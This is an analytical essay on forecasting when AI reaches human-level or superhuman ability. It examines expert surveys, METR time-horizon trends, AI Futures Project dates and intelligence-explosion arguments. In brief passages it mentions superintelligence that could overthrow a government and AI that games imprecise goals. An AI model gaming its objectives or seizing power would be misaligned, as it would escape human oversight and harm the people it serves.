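Judging by the answers about particular jobs, general optimism about technology in Asia doesn't explain the gap very well. The Asian and North American groups almost agreed about truck drivers, at 10.2 and 10.6 years. The Asian group put the automation of AI researchers 109 years away, later than the European group's 80 years. The survey doesn't show whether the groups understood HLMI differently or really expected different things.

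Later surveys also found a gap, though their comparisons differ. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers educated in Asia gave timelines 49% shorter than those educated in North America, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once they added survey features such as wording to the model. In a 2023 survey, the Asian group expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else combined.

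Seniority and reputation seem to matter much less. In 2016, neither years since starting a PhD nor citation count predicted a researcher's HLMI date. Grace and colleagues found no significant effect of either in 2023, though they had this information for only about 200 people and could easily have missed a modest effect. So there is no sign that experienced or famous researchers have converged on a different date from everyone else.

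Other kinds of expertise don't explain much of the disagreement either. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. It found that the differences between these groups were small compared with the disagreement within them.

Many researchers don't seem to realise how much they disagree. Grace points out that when the 2016 survey asked researchers how much their view of the date of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, more than half chose "not much". By 2023 the figure was 44%, with 46% choosing "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Some who chose "not much" were probably right, but the forecasts are so scattered that it seems unlikely that half the field is close to the middle.

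### Who answers the surveys

Most of the researchers who receive these surveys don't answer them. The response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. If people who expect HLMI soon are more likely to reply, the surveys' forecasts will be too early, and a larger survey will have the same problem. If the people who ignored the 2023 survey would have given probabilities ten points lower on average than those who replied, the average for everyone invited would be 8.5 points lower than the published one, because non-respondents make up 85% of the group.

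Grace and colleagues tried to avoid attracting people with strong opinions. Their invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and they offered $50 for a survey that took about 16 minutes. Before the main survey, they tested the payment on small groups, and people who were offered it replied substantially more often than people who weren't. Of those who answered anything, 95% reached the end, so few could have dropped out when they saw the questions about HLMI.

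They also used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among the respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee. Most of these characteristics had no significant association with people's forecasts, so the imbalance probably didn't move the date much. Region was the exception, because people in Asia were slightly less likely to reply and people educated there gave earlier dates. This would make the published date a little too late.

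The equivalent check in 2016 had similar results. Respondents averaged about 2,740 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,530 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents. Grace and colleagues call these differences small, which understates them, but neither citations nor seniority predicted the forecasts.

None of this rules out the possibility that researchers' opinions affected whether they replied. Of two researchers with the same job, age and citation count, the one more interested in the future of AI might be more likely to reply. The best evidence against a large effect is that only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. That figure should have been higher if enthusiasts were heavily overrepresented. But someone can have a strong hunch about HLMI without having thought about it a great deal.

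The choice of whom to invite could also matter, since ESPAI covers only authors at machine learning venues. In 2017, the computer scientist Toby Walsh asked AI experts and roboticists an almost identical question. The median 50% date was 2061 for the AI experts and 2065 for the roboticists, compared with 2057 for the machine learning researchers. Grace and colleagues point out that these differences are tiny compared with the gap between Asia and North America.

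### From many answers to one curve

Even if researchers ask the right people a good question, the forecast they publish could depend on how they fit a curve to each person's answers and how they combine the curves.

A gamma distribution has two adjustable numbers, its shape and its scale. It can pass through any two of a respondent's points, but usually not all three. The fitting procedure minimizes the squared errors in probability, and sometimes the resulting curve matches two points almost exactly and misses the third. Adamczewski gives the example of a respondent who thought an event was 90% likely within 150 years. The fitted curve made it 99.98% likely, an error of only ten percentage points, but one that changes the odds from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1.

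Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried a measure of error that is stricter about probabilities near 0% and 100%, and then curves flexible enough to pass through all three points. The individual fits improved, but the combined forecast hardly changed. He says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small, though most of the original fits were acceptable.

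Combining the curves makes more difference. Suppose three experts give a 1%, a 20% and a 90% chance of HLMI by some year. There are at least three reasonable ways to summarise them:

- The mean is (1 + 20 + 90) / 3, or 37%.
- The median is the middle answer, 20%.
- The geometric mean of odds is about 22%. The experts' odds are 1/99, 1/4 and 9, which multiply to about 0.0227. The cube root of that is 0.283, and odds of 0.283 correspond to a probability of 0.283 / 1.283.

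The mean is the right answer if one of the three experts is correct and there is no way to tell which. It is sensitive to the expert who said 90%. If she had said 60%, the mean would drop to 27% and the median would stay at 20%. But differences between very small probabilities barely affect the mean. If the first expert had said 0.1% instead of 1%, the mean would still be 37%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 22% to 12%.

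That sensitivity is good only if the first expert has excellent reasons for saying 0.1% and isn't just overconfident. The geometric mean of odds can't be used directly on the ESPAI answers, because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the mean zero whatever the others answered. Adamczewski could avoid this only by replacing extreme answers with milder ones, and the result then depended heavily on where he set the limit.

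Averaging the years is no better. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean number of years until HLMI would be 90% likely was about 457,000. The remaining options are the mean of the probabilities, which ESPAI uses, and the median.

#### What changed in Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski merged the questions about tasks and occupations, used the flexible curves, and took the median instead of the mean. The table compares his result with his reconstruction of the original method, which gives a 50% date for occupations of 2110 rather than the published 2116.

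| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (FAOL), mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Tasks and occupations merged, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The 50% date of 2073 lies between the two original dates, as expected from a merger. The 80% date is earlier than both originals, which merging alone could not produce. It comes from using the median instead of the mean. A minority of respondents think full automation will take many centuries or never happen. Their low probabilities pull down the mean at late dates but have little effect on the median once most respondents are confident. At early dates, the minority who expect automation very soon raise the mean but barely affect the median. The median curve therefore starts later and rises more steeply, which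 makes the forecast look more confident.

Zhang and colleagues saw something similar when they took the medians of the two numbers that define each person's gamma curve. The 50% date stayed close to the one from averaging, but the curve was steeper. They suspect it was steeper partly because a gamma curve always reaches 100% eventually, even if the person it represents thinks HLMI may never come.

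Adamczewski has high confidence that the flexible curves are an improvement, but they make almost no difference. Switching to the median makes a large difference, but he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly for convenience, since the median gives the same result whether you combine probabilities or years. So the 55 years between his 20% and 80% dates are not good evidence that expert opinion is more definite than the original curves suggested.

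#### Why a narrow band is not agreement

The published ESPAI curves have a shaded 95% confidence band. To produce it, the researchers repeatedly resample the people who replied, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the average curve each time. The band shows how much the average would vary if they had surveyed different people from the same population.

The 95% confidence band around a survey's average shows almost nothing about whether the respondents agree. If half of 1,700 surveyed researchers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2050 and half gave 90%, the average would be 50%. The band would run from about 48% to 52%, even though every answer was more than 35 points away from it.

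The ESPAI researchers interpret the band correctly, but casual readers could easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski replaced it with a band containing the middle half of individual curves. He considered a wider band, but one that includes 95% of individuals covers almost the whole graph.

### When a share of votes becomes a probability

The meaning of a forecast can also change between the questionnaire and the summary. One question in the first LEAP report, from November 2025, gave three scenarios for AI by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it outperforms every freelance programmer and writes novels good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario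 a 23% chance.

But the panellists had been asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Critics pointed out that the answers are forecasts of vote shares, not probabilities. A candidate expected to get 55% of the vote may have a 90% chance of winning.

Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 80% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 15% to choose the rapid scenario anyway, because people will interpret the same events differently. She should therefore expect 21.5% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario (0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 15%). Someone who reads that answer as her probability of rapid progress would think she is more than twice as confident of it as she is. The same misreading would understate the confidence of a panellist who thinks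 rapid progress very likely.

It is also unclear which question people answered. The scenarios filled several pages, and at least one participant later admitted to giving a probability instead of a vote share by mistake. If others did the same, the average of 23% mixes vote shares with probabilities, and no correction to the report can separate them.

The institute revised the report in response to say that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. But its researchers defended the question, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a vote gives the institute something definite to score forecasts against. They also argued that asking about the panel makes a forecast less dependent on one person's own idea of "rapid", and that the report's main findings had other support.

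The first argument is a good one, because a forecast that nobody can score is of limited use for testing forecasters. But it only justifies asking about the vote, not leaving out the simpler question of what each expert believes. The third argument is fair to the report as a whole, since this was one question out of 18. But it was one of the few about AI progress in general, so it was one of those people were most likely to quote.

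Critics also objected that the panellists could choose only among the three scenarios. Someone who expected AI to stall completely would have to choose "slow progress", although that scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher. The institute's researchers replied that the question asked for the best match and was not meant to cover extreme outcomes, but they agreed that the report should have made this clear. They added that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened, so people disagreed about the current state of AI as well as its future.

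Researchers can ask for the probability directly. Karger and colleagues, several of whom work at the same institute, used very similar scenarios and asked all respondents for their own probability of each. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance of moderate or rapid progress by 2030. The average LEAP expert had expected 72% of the panel to choose one of those two scenarios. The two studies surveyed different people at different times, so the gap of about 11 points may have nothing to do with the wording. The institute could test this by putting both questions to the same panel, as one of the critics suggested.

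## Why experts who mean the same thing still disagree

Two people can understand a forecasting question in the same way and still give very different probabilities. In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the chance of an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, and progress becomes so fast that AI soon surpasses every human expert. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that Erdil gives about a 20% chance of this before 2029 and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

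The two disagree mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research. Other experts disagree about whether today's methods can produce such an AI at all, or about which trend to use to forecast when it will arrive.

### Whether present methods are enough

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Scaling means training the same kind of system with more data and computing power.

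The usual argument for this answer has three steps:

1. Today's AI lacks abilities that people use in almost every job, such as learning from a few examples and building on what they learned last week.
2. More data and computing power improve the skills that AI already has, but don't supply the missing ones.
3. AGI therefore needs new methods, and nobody can say when someone will invent them.

The second step looks weaker than it did in March 2025. Patel (2026) points out in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI has since solved Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, though it still can't work as his video editor. Companies achieved much of this progress with reinforcement learning, in which an AI attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. It isn't clear whether more reinforcement learning counts as scaling up a current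 approach or as a new method, so it's hard to say whether the 76% have been proved wrong.

They can also point to the kinds of work in which AI has improved least. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. In November 2026, METR expanded its tests to include tasks that require more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that AI designed for them useful, and AI was worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on such open-ended tasks.

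The third step is the weakest, because someone can think scaling is not enough and still expect AGI soon. Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI lacks basic learning abilities, yet he expects superintelligence by 2030. He thinks AI will get good at machine learning research first, because that research has many measurable goals, and will then help invent whatever is missing. The AAAI question was not about dates, so its result is much weaker evidence for long timelines than it first appears.

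### Which trend, and how far it has to go

Many forecasters who expect AGI soon start from METR's time horizon. To measure it, METR records how long human experts take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI agents attempt the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results to show how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80% horizon, which is shorter, is the length at which it predicts success 80% of the time.

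A 50% horizon of five hours means that an AI would succeed at half of the tasks that take a person five hours. The AI might finish one of these tasks in ten minutes, so the horizon is not the length of time it can work alone. The figure also does not apply to every kind of work. A model with a long horizon in programming may be very bad at planning a wedding.

The horizon has grown roughly exponentially, and the growth has sped up. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November 2026 the best models could complete tasks that take people about a working week, and the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

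#### From doublings to a date

To get a date from this trend, a forecaster needs the present horizon, the doubling time, and the horizon that the milestone requires. The number of doublings left is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the required horizon to the present one. Multiplying that number by the doubling time gives the time until the milestone.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the best models' 80% horizon on 1 September 2026 at 26.7 hours. The estimate is converted to METR's measure from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests. If an automated coder needs an 80% horizon of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, the horizon has to become 75 times longer, which takes 6.2 doublings. At four months per doubling, that would take 25 months, until September 2028.

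Naam thinks the reconstruction's figure of 26.7 hours is far too high for real work. Naam estimates a horizon of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data on its own research, so the reconstructed figure is 133 times as long. The equivalent figure for Google is about 9 minutes. The table shows when the horizon would be long enough under different assumptions, counting from September 2026.

| Present 80% horizon | Doubling time | Date if one working year is enough | Date if three working years are needed |
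|---|---|---|---|
| 26.7 hours | 4 months | September 2028 | April 2029 |
| 26.7 hours | 5.5 months | July 2029 | April 2030 |
| 12 minutes | 4 months | February 2031 | August 2031 |
| 12 minutes | 5.5 months | October 2032 | June 2033 |

Tripling the requirement adds only 1.6 doublings, or six to nine months. Even the 133-fold disagreement about what AI can do today is only about seven doublings, which moves the date by a little over two years if each doubling takes four months.

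Naam's more important claim is that the horizon in OpenAI's real work also grew much more slowly between June and October than it would have on METR's trend. If the horizon started at 12 minutes and doubled once a year, it would not reach one working year until December 2039.

Naam lists three possible replies to his argument: the conversion from test scores may be poor, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some tasks at a company may be impossible. If nobody can do 15% of the tasks, an AI has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, so its measured horizon will be very short even if it is excellent. But impossible tasks would not obviously explain slow growth.

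The trend could also speed up. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, perhaps because a person who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year project. This assumption matters more the longer the extrapolation. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the 25-month wait would shrink to 19 months, and the 53-month wait from a 12-minute horizon would shrink to 30.

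Measuring the starting point is getting harder too. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that its revised test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, had relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR soon afterwards estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress at four months per doubling. METR's November update included much longer tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

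#### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

In April 2026, Kokotajlo reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months. He also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. Over ten doublings, the shorter doubling time shortens the forecast by 15 months. The lower horizon shortens it by just over six months at the new rate. His median date for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland changed his estimate of the doubling time to 4.5 months, and his median moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

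The two changes rest on different kinds of evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues based the new doubling time on METR's revised measurements and results from three new models. Nobody can yet measure what horizon an automated coder needs, because nobody has built one. Kokotajlo lowered that requirement because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That may have been good judgement, but another forecaster could have been equally impressed and left the requirement at three years.

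By August the team preferred another trend, coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so Lifland and colleagues extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 for the present and 20 for an automated coder, so the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months at his median doubling time of five months, which gives a date of May 2028.

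This method avoids guessing a required horizon, but people disagree about the present uplift. METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 in one study, but considered this too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey, and they may well have overestimated. Raising the present uplift from 1.2 to 4, with the other two numbers unchanged, moves the forecast from May 2029 to September 2027.

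Kokotajlo got similar dates from three methods, based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue, which the forecasters found encouraging. This agreement is only modest support for the dates, because all three methods extrapolate recent exponential growth and would all fail if that growth stopped.

The three forecasters also disagree with one another about that possibility. Their August medians for an automated coder were only about two years apart, but Kokotajlo was 90% confident of one by April 2030, Brendan Halstead by January 2050 and Lifland by October 2070. They share a model and talk constantly but still disagree, mostly about how likely the trend is to stall, which recent data can't show.

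In November the team moved its dates again, this time because of evidence that AI was already speeding up AI research. Lifland and colleagues forecast the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in several ways. They got mid-2028 by extrapolating the productivity gains that staff report, and late 2027 by extrapolating Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the simulated futures that matched the new evidence.

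### Whether automated research keeps speeding up

The new evidence came from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that growth in training compute could not explain this. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is a factor of 1.7, the figure the AI Futures forecasters use.

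The estimate is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the tests gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies reduced the central figure to 1.4. Most readers can't judge the rest of the evidence, because Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. METR warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

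#### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must be making researchers about ten times faster. Her reasoning is as follows:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and from better algorithms. AI research speeds up only the algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast as before, perhaps two to three times.
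2. Better algorithms require experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, doubling or tripling the rate takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first. After several months of faster progress the remaining ones are harder, so the labour gain now has to be larger still, at around ten times.

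Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from its internal models, which is consistent with this conclusion. But the conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate, because the second step squares it. If the true speed-up is 1.4, squaring it gives only about 2. Cotra herself calls the figure of ten very uncertain.

The same square root also shows why progress might not explode. If AI made researchers 100 times faster but companies had no more computing power for experiments, algorithms would improve only ten times faster. If labour mattered less than Cotra assumes, with an exponent of a quarter instead of a half, they would improve about three times faster. Both calculations assume that extra labour can always make up for some of the missing experiments. If it can't, the rate of progress would reach a ceiling however fast the researchers became.

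#### When the feedback loop takes off

Better AI speeds up AI research, which in turn makes AI better. Whether this leads to an explosion in AI progress depends on whether research speeds up more quickly than ideas get harder to find.

For example, suppose AI software takes six months to double in efficiency, and each further doubling takes 20% more research than the last. If each doubling also makes research 50% faster, each one takes 80% as long as the last (1.2 / 1.5). Ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times more efficient, then take 27 months instead of 60 at a steady pace. But if each doubling makes research only 10% faster, each one takes 9% longer than the last, and ten doublings take almost eight years.

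Both cases begin with AI speeding up research, so we can't tell from METR's finding that this has started which case we are in. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns so far. That is some evidence for the faster case, but a bottleneck might appear only when research is much faster than it is now.

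#### What might hold it back

Computing power for experiments is one possible bottleneck. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast episode with the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson, raises the problem that some breakthroughs work only at large scale, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A thousand AI researchers limited to small experiments might test an idea like this, see no benefit and discard it. The most promising reply is that AI could get better at choosing experiments, a skill forecasters call research taste, and so learn more from each one. Nobody knows how far good taste can replace large experiments.

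Data is another candidate. The researcher Cindy Wu objected to Patel that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into precise ones that an AI can't game, and that this depends on having suitable data and training environments. Patel concedes that data is a big part of progress. A study he paid for compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that data accounted for more of the improvement. But he argues that the main gains came from better filtering and from synthetic data, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields. If he is right, AI could automate this work too. However, his study covered only the first stage of training, and Wu's objection applies most strongly to later stages, when companies teach AI to do particular jobs.

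People may also slow things down. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) describes a study, first reported by Ars Technica, in which AI coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people still had to review it. Human review is a bottleneck today, but it will matter less if AI becomes good enough to review its own work.

The physical world delays some milestones more than others. In a 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that AI would be slow to reshape society. His claim is compatible with an intelligence explosion inside a data centre, since hospitals and factories can take decades to adopt a technology that already exists. It conflicts with Kokotajlo's view only if AI has to learn from hospitals and factories to surpass the people who work there.

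### Inside views and outside views

All of these arguments rely on an inside view, which means forecasting AI by reasoning about how it works. Taking an outside view means setting those details aside and looking at what happened in similar cases. People who take an outside view tend to be more sceptical of an imminent explosion, because earlier forecasts of human-level AI have failed. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could do.

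A simple outside view uses only the fact that researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since about 1956 and have not succeeded. After *n* years of failure, Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of success within the next *m* years as *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). With 70 years of failure, the chance within the next three years is 3/74, or about 4%.

This is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing else about AI, but a forecast should also account for what AI can already do. The rule gives about 4% whether the best AI can play draughts or prove famous conjectures. It would give a similarly low probability the year before human-level AI arrived.

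Experts' forecasts also depend on which past forecasts they treat as similar. Forecasts of human-level AI have mostly been too early, whereas many recent forecasts of the next year's progress have been too cautious. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By early March, she thought this was much too conservative. It isn't obvious whether a forecast for 2029 is more like Simon's forecast of human-level AI or Cotra's one-year forecast.

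#### Hanson's fractional progress

The economist Robin Hanson tried to build an outside view from what experts know best, the history of their own subfields. From about 2012, he asked a small number of AI researchers what fraction of the distance to human ability their subfield had covered in the previous 20 years. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, and hardly anyone had noticed progress accelerating.

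If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years and continues at the same rate, the rest takes 20 × (1 − *f*) / *f* years. That is 180 years for 10% and 380 years for 5%. Hanson therefore expected human-level AI to take centuries, while experts at the time who named a date directly usually chose one within a few decades.

Hanson's question has an important advantage because it asks researchers about the last 20 years of their subfield, which they have seen, instead of the next 20. But "distance to human ability" has no natural unit. An AI with a horizon of 26.7 hours has covered 1.3% of the distance to 2,000 hours if we count hours, but 63% if we count doublings from a horizon of one minute. A researcher who thinks in hours will be far too pessimistic if progress is exponential, and one who thinks in doublings will be too optimistic if it isn't.

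The answers have also changed. In the 2016 ESPAI, 67% of respondents thought progress in their field had been faster in the second half of their careers than in the first, and only 10% thought it had been slower. In the 2023 survey, answers to its version of Hanson's question implied that the median area would reach human level in 19 years. The two groups of respondents were very different, but a method whose estimates fall from centuries to 19 years in about a decade can't provide the stable anchor that people want from an outside view.

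Hanson's method also suits some milestones better than others. Full automation depends on the slowest subfield, so slow progress in robotics would delay it. An intelligence explosion requires rapid progress only in the skills that AI research uses. Someone could therefore accept most of Hanson's estimates for subfields that don't depend on those skills and still agree with Kokotajlo about 2027.

### Where 20% and over 50% come from

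Kokotajlo's argument for an early explosion has three premises. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that if they don't, they may well do so in 2028 or 2029. He thinks progress will probably accelerate a lot once they have. He then expects today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need, to disappear quickly.

Erdil says he differs from Kokotajlo mainly on the second premise. He doesn't think there is enough evidence that AI could improve itself by many orders of magnitude with roughly the same chips and the same real-world data. In the conversation he put the chance of this at 10–20% over the three years to late 2029, so his probability for an explosion before 2029 may be slightly lower than the 20% in Patel's summary.

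That disagreement about the feedback loop is enough to produce the whole gap between the two forecasts, as some invented numbers show. If there is a 75% chance that companies automate AI research in time, and a 70% chance that an explosion follows quickly, the overall chance is 53%. Someone who accepts the 75% but gives the second step only a 27% chance gets 20% overall. Neither forecaster gave these numbers, and Erdil may also expect automation later than Kokotajlo does.

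They agree on more than you would guess from their headline numbers. Erdil expects substantial near-term progress, with AI able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Patel reports that both think society needs a serious plan for what is coming. But without an intelligence explosion, Erdil expects the remaining progress to take much longer, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

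Closing the gap would not take very strong evidence. Erdil would move from 20% to 50% after seeing something four times as likely in a world heading for an explosion as in one that isn't, because 20% is odds of 1 to 4 and 50% is even odds. He might see such evidence if research at the leading companies kept accelerating while their computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. If the speed-up levelled off near its present size, Kokotajlo would lower his estimate.

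Other well-informed people fall in between or go further. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows AI down. That is a higher probability for one year than Erdil gives for three. These forecasters know the same public evidence, so their starting assumptions about feedback loops must explain much of the disagreement.

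Published evidence has also pointed in different directions within a single year. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario. By August they had raised this to 70–90%. In November, they calculated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario. The first two figures average many kinds of prediction, while the third covers only one, so people who expected an explosion and people who didn't could each cite a figure that supported their view.

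### Incentives and self-selection

Both AI companies and academics have motives that could influence these beliefs. The companies need investors, and they tend to attract people who expect AGI soon. An academic who has spent 20 years on a method that the companies ignore would rather believe that scaling will fail, and this may have affected some answers to the AAAI survey.

Motives like these can explain why someone holds a belief, but the belief may still be true. The motives are also a poor match for the positions people take in this debate. Erdil works for one of the largest AI developers and gives the lower probability, while Kokotajlo left OpenAI and now wants the companies to slow down.

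Claims that depend on trust deserve less weight when the people making them have an incentive to exaggerate. In early November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might "imminently" reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. A company about to sell shares has an interest in sounding successful. Staff estimates of a 12-fold gain also deserve caution, because enthusiasts may overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR's tests of Anthropic's models depend much less on anyone's enthusiasm, though outsiders still have to trust METR about the evidence that Anthropic removed.

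Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that because it would be a good reason to doubt an automated coder by 2029 if nobody at the AI companies expected one, the expectations of researchers who do must count in its favour. They are right, but self-selection may make this evidence very weak. Companies that recruit people who expect such milestones soon will employ some of them whether or not the milestone is near.

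Suppose the chance of finding such believers is 99% if the automated coder is coming by 2029 and 90% if it isn't. Someone who started at 50% would move only to 52% after finding them, but would have dropped to 9% after finding none. Those researchers' reasons could be much stronger evidence than their belief, but many of the reasons involve unreleased models and confidential experiments.

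## What the 2016 survey asked about Go, and how it was misreported

In 2017, some news sites cited Go as evidence that AI researchers are poor forecasters of AI. According to Robotics Law Journal's *Oxford AI Predictions* (2017), experts in a recent survey had not expected AI to surpass people at Go until about 2027. "This was in 2015, remember," the writer added, saying that AlphaGo's success "took two years rather than 12". InsideHook also dated the forecasts to 2015. It reported that researchers had expected AI to win at Go by 2027, but that this had "already happened last week".

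The survey was the first ESPAI, and these accounts get nearly everything about its Go forecast wrong. The researchers answered in 2016, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol. They were forecasting a much harder feat than that, and none of their published answers works out to 2027.

### The question and its answers

Grace and colleagues collected the answers from 3 May to 28 June 2016, starting about seven weeks after AlphaGo's match against Lee. The Go milestone was a program that could beat the world's top players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". The full question is in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*.

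A note under the question explained how demanding this was by pointing out that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life. Lee's total works out to about five games a day for 27 years. At that pace, AlphaGo's games would have taken about 55,000 years.

So the question was about how quickly a program can learn, and AlphaGo was its example of a program that needed far too much experience. A researcher could know about AlphaGo's victory and still think this milestone was decades away. The victory can't have refuted the forecasts, because everyone who made them had just read AlphaGo's name in the question.

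Only 42 researchers answered the Go question, some by naming years and others by giving probabilities. As with HLMI, those who named years gave much earlier forecasts. The table shows the median answers that AI Impacts published for each wording, and the 50% point of the paper's combined curve. The last column gives a sentence that a reporter could have written, if the article also explained the limit on practice.

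| Researchers | Forecast | What a reporter could have written |
|---|---|---|
| Those who named years | 10% in 3.5 years, 50% in 8.5 years, 90% in 19.5 years | Asked to name a year, the typical researcher gives even odds by about the end of 2024. |
| Those who gave probabilities | 10% within 10 years, 25% within 20 years, 60% within 50 years | Asked for a probability, the typical researcher gives a one-in-four chance by 2036. |
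| Everyone, in the combined curve | 50% in 17.6 years | On average, researchers give a 50% chance by about 2034. |

The people who gave probabilities were not asked for a 50% date, but a straight line between their last two answers reaches 50% after about 41 years, in the late 2050s. The same question therefore supports a date in the 2020s, the 2030s or the 2050s, depending on the wording. Only about 20 people answered each wording, so chance could also have shifted any of these dates by several years.

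Even if 2027 had been the correct 50% date, it would not have justified the story, because a 50% date leaves an even chance of success before then. An early success counts against such a forecast to the extent that the forecaster thought success that early was unlikely, which depends on the probability they gave to the early years. The researchers who named years, for instance, gave the Go milestone a 10% chance of being reached by about the end of 2019.

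### Where 2015 and 2027 came from

Robotics Law Journal's writer got the survey date wrong, seemingly by assuming that the survey took place in the same year as the conferences used to select participants. Grace and colleagues invited everyone who had published at either of two machine learning conferences in 2015, and the journal's article gives the months of both, July and December. The survey's real dates are in the paper's supplementary information.

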